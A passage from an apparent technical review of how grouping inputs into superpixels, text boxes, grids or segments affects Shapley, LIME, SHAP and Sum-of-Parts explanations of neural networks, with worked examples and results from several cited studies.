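The language examples are less clear-cut. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large and the first LLaMA model, both old by current standards, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a $Q$ of 0.743 in BERT and 0.746 in LLaMA. A randomly chosen group from another review, "rivaling blair", which includes only part of the film title "Blair Witch", had a $Q$ of 0.425 in BERT. This is lower, as expected, but still far above the 0.013 of the bad groups in the toy test. For "rivaling", $R$ was 0.145 and $R'$ was 0.391, so a word's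 score also depends on whether opposite effects are allowed to cancel. Two phrases from two sentences are too few to show how often the measure agrees with human judgement, or what score separates a good group from a bad one.

They also tested two small image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, on handwritten digits and tiny photographs. Groups of neighbouring regions that showed something recognizable, such as a horse's head, got high values, and randomly chosen groups got low ones. The results agreed less well with human judgement for KataGo, a Go program. Five expert players found that some stone patterns with strong interactions did not fit their intuition. This may count in the method's favour, since KataGo plays better than people and does not have to divide the board the way they do.

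All of these experiments on real data used about ten units, which the researchers or the Go players had picked by hand. Computing every interaction among ten units takes 1,024 masked inputs, and the exact calculation is infeasible for an image with 49 groups. A user would have to choose a few candidates first and would miss any interaction with anything outside that selection.

### Two scores for the same group

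The coalition attribution is a different quantity from the Shapley value that a group receives after regrouping. Arithmetic on the four-unit example shows how different:

| Group | Sum of its units' Shapley values | Coalition attribution | Shapley value after regrouping | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c | 8 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| a, d | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |

The theorem gives a gap of zero for the group of b and c, because the network never uses one without the other, yet merging them changed the score of a and reversed the ranking. It gives the largest possible gap for the group of a and d, although merging them does not change any other score and gives exactly the sum of 4 and 5. So the theorem does not explain the conflict in the original definition if the group's score is its ordinary Shapley value, which software such as SHAP would estimate. A high $Q$ is evidence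 that the network uses the units together, but merging them can still change the other scores.

Another weakness of the coalition attribution, which Zheng and colleagues prove, is that it is zero for any group containing even one unit that never affects the output. Adding such a unit to the group of a, b and c lowers its score from 12 to 0. A region of a photograph will usually contain some pixels that hardly matter, so the score makes sense for a handful of carefully chosen units but not for thousands of pixels.

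The other weakness is that the network's outputs alone do not determine the score. Suppose a review's positivity falls by 6 when "boring", "disappointing" or both are visible. One can describe this as an OR interaction of −6, which gives the pair a coalition attribution of −6. One can also describe it with AND interactions of −6 for each word and +6 for the pair to avoid double counting, which gives the pair a coalition attribution of +6. Both descriptions match every masked output, and both give each word a Shapley value of −3. Zheng and colleagues choose the description with the smallest total interaction strength, which here is the sensible OR description (6 against 18). In a real network, an optimizer has to find that description, and the sign of a group's score could depend on how well the optimizer succeeds.

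### When regrouping leaves the scores alone

There are conditions under which the partition matters much less. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, wanted to explain predictions from tables with many columns, and they compared two ways of scoring a group of columns. One treats each group as a single player in the Shapley formula. The other computes a Shapley value for every column and adds them up afterwards. They prove that the two agree under a pair of conditions:

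- The model's output is a sum of separate parts, one for each group, with no part depending on more than one group.
- The groups are statistically independent of one another.

Under these conditions, a group's score is the value of its own part for this input minus the average value of that part, so splitting or merging the other groups does not change the score.

The independence condition is needed because Jullum and colleagues replace hidden values with values that are plausible given the visible ones. Correlated inputs then behave like an OR interaction even in a model that has none. Suppose a model uses only one column, and two other columns are perfect copies of it. Seeing any one of the three reveals the value, so each gets a third of the score. If two of them are merged into a group, the pair gets half the score instead of two thirds. If hidden values are instead replaced with a fixed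 value such as black, the visible values don't affect the replacement, and the condition on the model is sufficient by itself.

That condition is demanding because hiding a given group must always change the output by the same amount, whatever else is visible. An image classifier's probabilities will often fail to meet it because they cannot exceed 1. If either a dog's head or its legs alone would raise the probability of "dog" from near zero to 0.9, the two together cannot raise it by 1.8. Zheng and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit, but that removes only the interactions caused by the limit on probabilities.

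Jullum and colleagues say that their conditions are rarely met in practice, and they simulated cases where the conditions fail. They drew ten correlated features, divided them into three or five groups, and measured the average difference between the two kinds of group score. In linear models the difference grew with the correlation between features. Adding products of two features from different groups did not change it. This fits the formula for interactions, because such a product involves only one feature from each group, and both kinds of score split its contribution equally between the two groups.

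With a non-linear model, however, such pairs produced a large difference even when the features were independent. The same formula predicts no difference for any model built from pairs of independent features, so the difference may come from sampling error in the simulation.

They also write that "there is no gold standard for grouping features" and suggest explaining a prediction with several groupings. In their car insurance example, they sort 23 columns into personal information, track record and car information, and put the length of time as a customer under track record. Someone else could reasonably call that personal information. If the model combines it with a driver's age or past claims, moving it there could change all three scores.

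### Letting the network choose the partition

If the inputs' meaning does not determine how to group them, perhaps their interactions in the network can. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) proposes putting interacting inputs in the same group and keeping the others apart. Its motivating example is the function $X_1+2X_2X_3$, where all three inputs equal 1 and their averages are 0. Each input has a Shapley value of 1, but setting $X_2$ or $X_3$ to 0 lowers the output by 2, while setting $X_1$ to 0 lowers it by 1. If $X_2$ and $X_3$ are grouped, their group scores 2 and $X_1$ scores 1, which matches how much the output falls when each group is set to 0.

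Their algorithm checks whether two sets of inputs interact by comparing their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it splits one of the sets in half and tests each half, continuing down to individual inputs. The number of tests grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. In the four-unit example, the correct grouping is a, b and c together, with a score of 12, and d alone, with a score of 5. The algorithm would detect that a interacts with the other three units together, but once b and c are in different halves, it would find no interaction between a and either half. All four units would stay separate, with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 5.

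When the search finds every interaction, the groups meet the additivity condition, so no interaction is split between groups. In real networks the groups may then be too large, since a chain of interactions can join inputs that have little to do with each other. If a interacts with b, b with c, and so on across an image, the only group is the whole image and its score is the whole output. Raising the threshold prevents this, but the user who sets the threshold is again choosing the partition. Sivill and Flach point out that the removal method also affects which inputs interact.

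### Is it enough to report the partition?

A natural reply is that this dependence is harmless as long as the explanation comes with its partition. The Shapley value for a stated partition and removal method is a definite number that anyone can recompute. A radiologist who asks about organs has already chosen the groups, so she need not worry that other groups would give different scores.

This reply answers the charge that the scores are arbitrary, but it does not help anyone decide which partition to report. A person who wanted a to look more important than d could merge b and c, say so openly, and publish a correct explanation. Readers who preferred separate units could not work out those scores from the published ones, because 6, 6 and 5 fit a network that needs a, b and c together, one that combines a with b and does not use c, and one with no interactions at all.

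Scores are also hard to compare between inputs. A segmentation algorithm draws new superpixels for every image, so a dog's ear might score higher in one photograph than in another only because the algorithm divided the background differently. Reporting both partitions would alert a careful reader to this problem, but measuring how much of the difference comes from the grouping requires experiments in which only the grouping changes.

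Disclosing how the inputs were grouped also doesn't reveal what the grouping hides. In the document study, labelling an explanation "SLIC superpixels" would have been honest, but the explanation would still have missed most of the printed codes.

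## The view that the model itself must be built around groups

A third view is that engineers should change the network itself, rather than only choose better groups or disclose them. They should build networks that compute their output from groups, so that the explanation is part of the computation. On this view, explaining a finished network is too late. For some functions, no list with one score per unit can be faithful, and anyone explaining the network afterwards has to guess which units belong together.

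*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) develops this view furthest. It works with *self-attributing* networks, whose output is a weighted sum of terms, each computed from a known part of the input.

### Errors on subsets of the input

You and colleagues measure how far a set of scores is from the effects it should describe. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the units in $S$ are visible and the rest are set to zero, and let $N$ be the set of all units. An explanation is a list of groups $G_1,\dots,G_m$ with scores $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$. The groups may overlap, and one score per unit is the special case where every group has one member. The *insertion error* and *deletion error* for a subset $S$ are

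$$\text{InsErr}(S)=\Big|v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{G_i\subseteq S}\alpha_i\Big|$$

$$\text{DelErr}(S)=\Big|v(N)-v(N\setminus S)-\sum_{G_i\cap S\neq\varnothing}\alpha_i\Big|$$

The first compares the rise in output when $S$ is added to a blank input with the scores of the groups that lie entirely within $S$. The second compares the fall in output when $S$ is removed with the scores of the groups that lose at least one unit. The total error sums these over every subset.

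Despite their similar names, these errors differ from the insertion and deletion scores that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed. Those scores depend only on the ranking of the units, so doubling every attribution would leave them unchanged. Doubling would change the errors, because they test the size of the attributions on all subsets.

### Why two units are enough to cause a problem

Suppose the output is 1 if two units are both visible and 0 otherwise. Removing the first unit, the second, or both lowers the output by 1. Scores $a$ and $b$ with no deletion error would need $a=1$, $b=1$ and $a+b=1$, which is impossible. The total error is at least 1, because

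$$|1-a|+|1-b|+|1-a-b|\ \ge\ \big|(1-a)+(1-b)-(1-a-b)\big|=1$$

The Shapley values, ½ and ½, reach this minimum, but so do scores of 1 and 0 and scores of 1 and 1, so the total error can't be used to choose between these three quite different explanations. A single group containing both units, with a score of 1, has no error.

### Larger products

For a product of $d$ units, You and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total deletion error, which a computer can calculate for any given $d$. They calculated it for 2 to 20 units and found that it closely follows $e^{0.665d-1.171}-1.03$. A product causes little insertion error, since scores of zero are wrong only for the full input. For insertion they therefore use a sum of two overlapping products, such as $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$, where the minimum error also seems to grow exponentially, but much more slowly. They prove the bounds but only conjecture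 that the exponential growth continues. An earlier version, *Sum-of-Parts Models* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023), likewise limits its proofs to 20 units.

For deletion, the growth can be worked out by hand. All units play the same role in a product, so at least one of the best lists gives them equal scores. For even $d$, the smallest total error is then $\binom{d}{d/2}-1$, which does grow exponentially. It is 1 for two units, 5 for four and 184,755 for twenty.

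But the number of subsets grows faster than the total error, so the average error per subset falls from 0.33 with two units to 0.18 with twenty. The insertion result is even weaker. For two overlapping products of 12 units each, with 18 units in all, giving every unit a score of zero produces a total error of only 128 across 262,144 subsets. The exponential growth in total error is therefore less serious than it sounds. More importantly, the error can't be zero, and it can be large for the subsets people care about. In the twenty-unit product, equal scores of 0.1 minimize the total error, but hiding any one unit lowers the output by 1 rather than 0.1.

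You et al. prove that if a function is a sum of $m$ terms, each depending on a subset of the units, then $m$ groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error. For $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$, one group contains the first two units and the other contains the last two, and each group has a score of 1. No partition could achieve zero error here, because the middle unit has to be in both groups.

However, the theorem doesn't show how to find the groups or how many a real network would need. In the worst case, there is an interaction for every subset of the input.

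### How a Sum-of-Parts model works

You and colleagues start with a trained network, which they call the *backbone*, and keep its weights fixed. For photographs, they use a Vision Transformer, which divides the image into 196 square patches. These patches are the units. The new model then computes its output in four steps:

1. A *group generator* uses attention, a learned measure of how strongly patches relate to each other, to form up to 20 groups. Each group keeps the top fifth of the patches, or about 39. A patch is either fully included or fully hidden, because a faint trace of it could still carry information.
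2. The backbone processes each group separately, with all other patches set to zero, and gives a prediction $y_i$ for each class.
3. A *group selector* compares the backbone's internal representation of each group with its representation of the class, and gives the group a weight $c_i$. The weights sum to 1, and many are exactly zero, so a reader has only a few groups to look at.
4. The output is $c_1y_1+\dots+c_my_m$.

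Training adjusts the generator and the selector using only the correct answers, so nobody has to mark which patches belong together. Keeping only the top fifth of the patches blocks the usual training signal, so You and colleagues multiply each group's prediction by the attention on the kept patches minus the attention on the dropped ones. If a group's prediction helps, training increases the attention on its patches.

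The contribution of a group, $c_iy_i$, is one of the numbers that the model adds up to get its answer. The explanation is therefore faithful by construction, in the sense that it doesn't rely on a surrogate like LIME's, which can fit a network badly.

This guarantee is narrower than it sounds, because the generator looks at the whole image to choose the groups, and the selector weighs the groups against each other. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and predictions of 10 and 5. The output is 8, and the contributions are 6 and 2. If someone hides the first group and runs the model again, all the weight might move to the second group. The output would then be 5, so it would fall by 3 and not by the 6 that the first group contributed. A Sum-of-Parts model can therefore have a large deletion error, even though it was built to avoid such errors.

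*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Under this standard, an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a chosen set of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Writing the output as a sum does not guarantee either condition. You et al. keep the backbone fixed and rely on earlier evidence that Vision Transformers handle blanked-out patches well.

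### The cost in accuracy

You and colleagues tested the method on photographs, reading-comprehension questions and simulated maps of matter in the universe. The backbones were a Vision Transformer, BERT and a small convolutional network, all small or old by current standards. For comparison, they turned methods such as LIME and SHAP into self-attributing models by running the backbone on only the top-scoring fifth of the input.

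| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Backbone | Sum-of-Parts | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet-S) | Error rate | 9.7% | 26.7% | 30.6% (SHAP) |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | Error rate | 31.8% | 36.6% | 36.6% (RISE) |
| Matter maps (CosmoGrid) | Mean squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 (SHAP) |

Sum-of-Parts did as well as or better than every alternative, but it made almost three times as many errors on photographs as the network it was built from. Sum-of-Parts' lead over SHAP may also come more from the number of groups than from how well the model chose them. The SHAP version had only one group, and cutting Sum-of-Parts from five groups to two raised its error rate by 6 percentage points, which is about the size of its lead.

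The 2023 version lost much less accuracy on ImageNet, scoring 88.8% compared with the backbone's 91.6%. Its masks could leave patches partly visible, which You and colleagues later disallowed because it leaks information. This leak may explain some of the difference, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

### Results on faithfulness

Sum-of-Parts gets a perfect 0 on a test of whether an explanation's scores add up to the model's prediction. Its design guarantees this, so the experiment adds no evidence. SHAP gets close, at 0.015, because Shapley values also have to add up. They can still split interactions between inputs.

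The insertion and deletion scores are more informative but harder to compare, because each method produces a different model. On photographs, Sum-of-Parts had the best insertion score (0.930, against 0.878 for SHAP) and a much better deletion score than SHAP (0.109 against 0.421). On reading comprehension, it had the best insertion score but the worst deletion score of the 12 methods. You and colleagues reply that the deletion score favours models that rely on a few units. If a model averages its evidence over several flowers in a photograph, removing one flower barely changes the output, so an explanation that gives that flower a small score is correct. This is a good argument, but it also means the strong deletion result on photographs shouldn't count for much.

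Another possible failure is that the generator recognizes the object first and encodes the answer in the shape of the groups. The weighted sum would then only decode that answer. To test this, You and colleagues trained separate networks to guess the class from the masks alone, without the image. A convolutional network got 0.10% right, chance level for 1,000 classes, compared with 13.4% for the masks of one gradient-based method. A simpler linear model got 2.62% right. So the masks carry some information about the answer, but far too little to explain the model's accuracy.

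### What people and cosmologists could learn from the groups

The groups overlapped with the labelled objects in photographs more than those of any other method (0.630, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.511 for the next best). In a separate test, three online workers viewed each of 100 images and had to pick the model's answer from explanations for four classes. Most methods did about equally well on this test, and none was clearly best.

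Cosmologists worked with the team on the matter maps but didn't rate the explanations. They helped define a measure of how well groups match known structures, namely voids, which contain little matter, and dense clusters. Sum-of-Parts scored 0.647 on this measure, ahead of the next best method at 0.529. The standard for clusters was lenient, since a group counted as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels were very bright.

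The team also used the weights to study which structures help predict two properties of the universe: the average density of matter, $\Omega_m$, and how unevenly it is spread, $\sigma_8$. In the 2023 version, clusters had more weight for $\sigma_8$ (14.8%) than for $\Omega_m$ (8.8%), which You and colleagues presented as part of a new finding. In the 2025 version, clusters had less weight for $\sigma_8$ (28.5%) than for $\Omega_m$ (34.0%). Both the definition of a cluster and the model had changed. Each explanation could be faithful to its own model, but a scientist who took either as a fact about the universe would have been relying on details of how the model was built.

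### Could explanations of finished networks use interactions instead?

The impossibility result rules out explanations that give only one score per unit, but an explanation of an existing network can also score groups. For the product of two units, it can give each unit 0 and the pair 1, which produces no insertion or deletion error and leaves the network's accuracy unchanged. The mathematics therefore supports scoring groups, while the argument for building them into the model depends on the practical difficulty of finding the right groups afterwards. The search is difficult because 196 patches have 19,110 pairs and vastly more combinations of three or more.

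Shapley Sets, the method that puts interacting inputs in the same group, is meant to find those groups in a finished model. Sivill and Flach tested it on three formulas with seven inputs each, and it recovered every group. Its average error was 0, compared with 0.34 to 1.14 for ordinary Shapley values. However, they defined the correct score for each input as the total for its whole group, so any method that divides the total among the inputs was bound to look wrong.

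Sivill and Flach also tested Shapley Sets on three real tabular datasets, using tree-based models. Removing the top-ranked group brought the prediction closer to the baseline, on average, than removing SHAP's top-ranked single input. On the Boston housing data, for example, the remaining distance was 0.007 to 0.020 for Shapley Sets and 0.046 for SHAP. Removing a group can take out more inputs at once, which may account for some of the gap, as Sivill and Flach acknowledge.

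Shapley Sets can only divide the inputs into groups that don't overlap. For $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$, the correct result is a single group of three inputs with a score of 2, which doesn't show that the function has two separate parts. Sum-of-Parts can represent both parts because its groups may overlap. But it always keeps the top fifth of the patches, so its groups aren't guaranteed to match the interactions either.

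### A new model with opaque parts

A built-in explanation describes only the model it is built into. Sum-of-Parts was wrong on 26.7% of the photographs and its backbone on 9.7%, so the two must have given different answers on at least 17% of them. The new model's groups therefore can't be used to explain why the original network classified a scan or refused a loan. Replacing the original network with the new model would make the explanation apply, but it would also mean more errors and 20 runs of the backbone for each input.

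The processing inside each group also stays hidden. If a model uses a single group containing the whole image, its output is exactly that group's contribution, so the explanation is perfectly faithful but uninformative. Smaller groups narrow down where the evidence is, but the backbone still processes each one as a black box. DebugML's *Sum of Parts*, a blog post about the 2023 version, shows a photograph of a goldfish in which two groups covering most of the fish have a combined weight of 0.3404 for "goldfish". Another group has a weight of 0.3398 for "hen". The explanation correctly shows that this group had almost as much weight as the two fish groups combined, but not why the backbone associated it with "hen".

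## How much explanations change when only the grouping changes

All three views assume that the choice of groups makes a real difference to an explanation. Testing this requires changing the groups while keeping the network and the input fixed. Several teams have done this, almost always on networks that are small or old by current standards.

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, ran one of the earliest tests of how grouping affects explanations. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognize blood cells infected with malaria and used LIME on 85 infected cells the network had classified correctly. For each cell, they measured the overlap between LIME's top superpixel and the area a person had marked as the sign of infection, where 1 is a perfect match. Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, averaged 0.52 with its standard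 settings and 0.89 after tuning. Three other tuned algorithms scored 0.86 (Felzenszwalb), 0.96 (SLIC) and 0.98 (Compact-Watershed).

Changing one algorithm's settings changed the overlap with a person's marking about three times as much as switching between the best and worst tuned algorithms. But Schallner and colleagues tuned each algorithm to maximize that overlap, and a high overlap doesn't show that the network used the marked area. Their experiment shows that the choice of groups can change an explanation a lot, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

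### Superpixels, text boxes and grids on the same documents

Telnoff and colleagues compared many more kinds of group in their document study. They explained one ResNet-50's outputs on invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confuses. The groups were superpixels, a plain grid of 4 by 4 cells, text boxes, or text boxes plus a grid that divides the rest of the page.

In the table, agreement is the rank correlation between repeated runs with the *same* groups, not between explanations with different groups. The last column is the SRG, which is insertion minus deletion.

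| Groups | Agreement | R squared | Insertion | Deletion | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes, rest as one group | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
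| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

Quickshift scored about as well as a random ranking, which would have an average SRG of zero, so its rankings contained almost no information about which parts of the page mattered. Text boxes on their own had the best insertion and deletion scores. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that aligning groups with a document's structure makes explanations more stable and more faithful.

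Part of the gain in agreement that seems to come from grouping by meaning may come from having fewer groups. The plain grid has the highest agreement of all, even though its lines cut through words and tables, and it has only 16 groups. SLIC must have produced at least 71 on some pages, because the identification code ranked as low as 71st.

A fairer comparison is between the plain grid and the text boxes combined with a 4 by 4 grid, because both cover the whole page, while text boxes alone do not. The plain grid does better on all four of the original measures. Adding text boxes also increases the number of groups, so this result doesn't show that text boxes are bad groups. But any benefit from their meaning was too small to make up for the larger number of groups.

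The finer grids show more directly that adding groups lowers agreement. The text boxes stay the same while the rest of the page goes from one group to as many as 300, and agreement falls steadily from 0.875 to 0.615. With a 10 by 10 grid, agreement is already lower than SLIC's, although every piece of text still has its own box.

### Why more groups make repeated runs disagree

The disagreement comes from sampling error in LIME's weights. Suppose each mask hides each group with probability one half, and there are many more masks than groups. The variance of the error in a weight is then about $4s^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of masks and $s$ is the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the weights that unlimited masks would give, the correlation between two runs is roughly

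$$\rho\approx\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+4s^2/N}$$

This ignores the extra influence that LIME gives to masks close to the full input, but it shows why the number of groups matters. With 1,000 masks, $s=0.2$ and $\tau=0.05$, the correlation is 0.94. If every group is divided into ten, each with a tenth of the original effect, $\tau$ falls to 0.005. If $s$ stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.14, and getting back to 0.94 would take 100 times as many masks.

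The measurements fit this pattern. When Telnoff and colleagues increased the number of masks from 100 to 8,000, agreement rose, and it rose sooner when there were fewer groups.

The meaning of the groups affects this correlation only indirectly. If one group contains exactly the item that the network relies on, that group's weight will stand out, which raises $\tau$. The surrogate may also fit better, which lowers $s$. Some of the 0.933 for text boxes may come from this, but the agreement score isn't enough to tell how much.

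### How strong is the evidence from the identification codes?

Text boxes exposed the network's reliance on identification codes, which SLIC mostly hid, and this is the better evidence for using them. Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC failed because its superpixels merged the small codes with the background. In one document, SLIC spread the code over several superpixels but still gave it noticeable weight, probably because the network relied on it so heavily. Earlier work they cite found that such codes affected 25% to 50% of predictions, which is consistent with the text-box explanations ranking the code first in a quarter of the documents.

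However, the comparison favours the boxes. Telnoff and colleagues picked the 15 documents where the boxes ranked the code first, then looked up SLIC's ranking in those same documents. They therefore left out any document where only SLIC ranked the code highly.

The comparison also covered only boxes and SLIC. Each cell of the 4 by 4 grid takes up a sixteenth of the page, so it would almost always mix the code with other content. The grouping with the highest agreement would probably work poorly for finding this shortcut.

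### Changing the shape but not the number

Pihlgren and Främling compared a 7 by 7 grid with SLIC superpixels grown from 49 starting points, which keeps the number of groups about the same while changing their shape. They tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling, smoothing and formula on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three older image networks. The tests used one image from each of 1,000 categories and took close to a billion queries.

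All their masks had soft edges, made either by enlarging a coarse grid, as RISE does, or by applying a Gaussian blur. They also compared two ways of scoring pixels. One gives every pixel its group's score, while the other blends the scores of nearby groups, so the map changes gradually across group boundaries.

Two of their five formulas are new here. Prediction Difference Analysis (PDA) subtracts the average output with a group hidden from the original output. Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU) uses the largest and smallest outputs instead of averages. The table shows the average SRG in percent.

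| Groups and mask edges | Scores | CIU | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, enlarged | Per group | 11.7 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| Grid, enlarged | Blended | 14.1 | 16.3 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Grid, blurred | Per group | 11.6 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, blurred | Blended | 14.4 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, blurred | Per group | 15.7 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
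| SLIC, blurred | Blended | 16.8 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

SLIC beat the grid with every formula. CIU's averages are hard to compare with the others because Pihlgren and Främling tested it only with the two simplest sampling schemes. With one score per group, switching from the blurred grid to SLIC added 2.2 to 2.9 points for the other four formulas. The best and worst of those formulas differed by at most 1.4 points in any row.

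They conclude that the formula matters less than the segmentation. This is true when each group has a single score. With blended scores, however, SLIC's advantage shrinks to 1.0 to 1.6 points, about the same as the difference of 1.2 to 1.3 points between formulas. Blending probably reduces the harm done by the grid's straight edges.

The sampling results show much larger differences. "Entropic" sampling starts with masks that hide or show nearly everything, much as SHAP usually does, and then moves towards more even mixtures of hidden and visible inputs.

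With each of the two simplest schemes, all five formulas had the same average SRG, which was 13.3 when hiding one group at a time and 14.9 when hiding all groups but one. The table gives Pihlgren and Främling's averages for the other two schemes, by number of masks.

| Formula | Random, 50 masks | Random, 400 | Random, 4,000 or 8,000 | Entropic, 50 masks | Entropic, 400 | Entropic, 4,000 or 8,000 |
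|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | 16.0 | 22.9 | 25.6 | 13.3 | 9.0 | 14.7 |
| LIME | 6.8 | 24.1 | 25.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| SHAP | 6.8 | 22.3 | 24.0 | 13.3 | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| RISE | 16.0 | 22.9 | 25.6 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 17.8 |

Switching from hiding one group at a time to using thousands of random masks raised the SRG by 11 to 12 points, far more than any change in the shape of the groups. For SHAP, random masks also did better than entropic ones, scoring 24.0 versus 18.8 in the largest setting.

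How much the formula matters depends on how the masks are sampled and how many there are. In the two simplest schemes and in entropic sampling with 50 masks, every formula ranks the groups identically, so including those settings in the averages makes the formulas look more alike. With 50 random masks, PDA and RISE scored more than twice as high as LIME and SHAP. A linear fit for 49 groups estimates 50 numbers, so 50 masks leave no spare data to average out errors. The claim that the formula hardly matters is safest for large random samples.

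SLIC uses only colour and position, so its advantage is evidence that boundaries should follow visible edges, not that groups need to be meaningful. The averages also don't show how often the top region changed. A gain of two points could come from slight improvements in every image or from large changes that mostly cancel out.

### A gradient study that reported little effect

By contrast, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, reported that the choice of segmentation algorithm and size had "minimal effect" on performance. They tried several of each, averaging gradients over each superpixel. Gradients measure how quickly the output changes as each pixel changes slightly.

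This conclusion rests on example pictures. It also wouldn't carry over to LIME or SHAP, because computing a gradient doesn't involve the groups, which only determine which pixel values to average afterwards. With gradients, merging two groups therefore can't change the score of a third, whereas merging b and c in the four-unit example raised the Shapley value of a from 4 to 6. Gradients also don't use random masks, so they have no sampling error from them.

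Other measurements in Gong and colleagues' paper show that the shape of the groups can matter even for gradient methods. On 200 photographs, they compared the same number of superpixels, squares and random sets of pixels. For the simplest gradient method, insertion minus deletion was 49.1 points with superpixels, 36.6 with squares and 19.9 with random sets. Superpixels also beat squares with three other gradient methods, by 6.5 to 12.6 points. A third measure, which correlates scores with drops in the output, hardly differed between superpixels and squares for the simplest method (27.2 against 26.8).

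Their main goal was stability, by which they mean that separately trained networks should yield similar maps. They prove that averaging over groups never increases the distance between a network's map and the map of an ideally trained one. The reason is simple. If two maps differ by $u_i$ at pixel $i$, averaging over a group $S$ replaces each $u_i$ with the group's mean $\bar u$, and

$$|S|\,\bar u^2\le\sum_{i\in S}u_i^2$$

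This guarantee holds for any partition, including a random one, so it doesn't require meaningful groups. In practice, 1,000 to 2,000 groups per image worked well, while very large superpixels reduced both stability and fidelity.

### Contradictory maps of the same flood

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a U-Net, a standard network design for outlining regions, that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They hid one region at a time, so their maps contain no sampling error when the values replacing the hidden region are fixed. A region's score is the average fall in the predicted probability of water across the rest of the area the network marked as flooded. A negative score means hiding the region raised that average probability.

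They first varied the regions, always filling them with the average background value. They used overlapping and non-overlapping squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, and superpixels of similar sizes. The non-overlapping squares divide each image into 4,096, 256 or 16 groups. Larger regions had larger scores, while squares and superpixels of similar size had scores in a similar range.

Shape mattered most for narrow features. A large square over a branch of a river also hides the banks, so its score combines the effects of both. A superpixel that follows the river covers mostly water, so the same stretch of river can get a different score. Schlegel and Hänsch compared these maps by eye, so it's hard to tell how large or common the differences were.

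The clearest contradictions came from changing the filling while keeping the squares 32 pixels wide:

- Filling squares with the lowest value in the image gave mostly positive scores, with the background usually scoring higher than the water. Water tends to look dark on radar, so this filling can make dry land look flooded.
- The average background value gave maps that varied with the scene. In some scenes the water supported the prediction, and in others it counted against it.
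- Shuffling the pixels within each square mainly highlighted shorelines, because shuffling destroys the boundary between water and land.

Two other fillings, a random value based on nearby pixels and a patch from another image, gave maps similar to the second kind. In one set of scenes with large areas of water, filling with the average background made the water look helpful and the background harmful. Shuffling the pixels reversed this, which a reader could not tell from either map alone.

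To judge faithfulness, Schlegel and Hänsch removed regions from the most to the least important, replacing water with average background and background with average water, and measured how well the network's water map still matched the reference. With the lowest-value maps, the match stayed near 0.8 (where 1 is perfect) at first and fell sharply only when the removals reached the water. With average-background maps, it fell quickly in two of the five sets of scenes and slowly in the other three, and no filling was best everywhere.

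Maps that ranked water first generally did better. This is partly expected, because the test turns water into background and then checks whether the network still detects water. The test covered only 44 images, about nine per set, and compared only fillings, not the sizes or shapes of the regions. Schlegel and Hänsch also sorted the scenes partly by their scores with the average-background filling. This accounts for some of the differences between sets for that filling, but not for why shuffling reversed the signs.

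### Groups of consecutive events

Sequences are simpler than images because each group is a run of consecutive points, so the only choice is where to cut. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight ways of cutting time series. Seven looked for natural breaks in the data, and one made segments of equal length. They tested these methods with four classifiers on five datasets, including recordings of hand movements and the brightness of stars, with series of 150 to 4,767 points.

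Equal segments matched or beat most of the other methods and took almost no computation. Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method, but they report no result in which only the number changes. They also note that most methods produced very similar segments, so the experiment was a weak test of whether natural breaks help.

The main exception was a ResNet that classified stars. Three of the methods cut the star time series into both very long and very short segments. These methods did worse than the others in one version of the faithfulness test and better in another, depending on what replaced the removed points.

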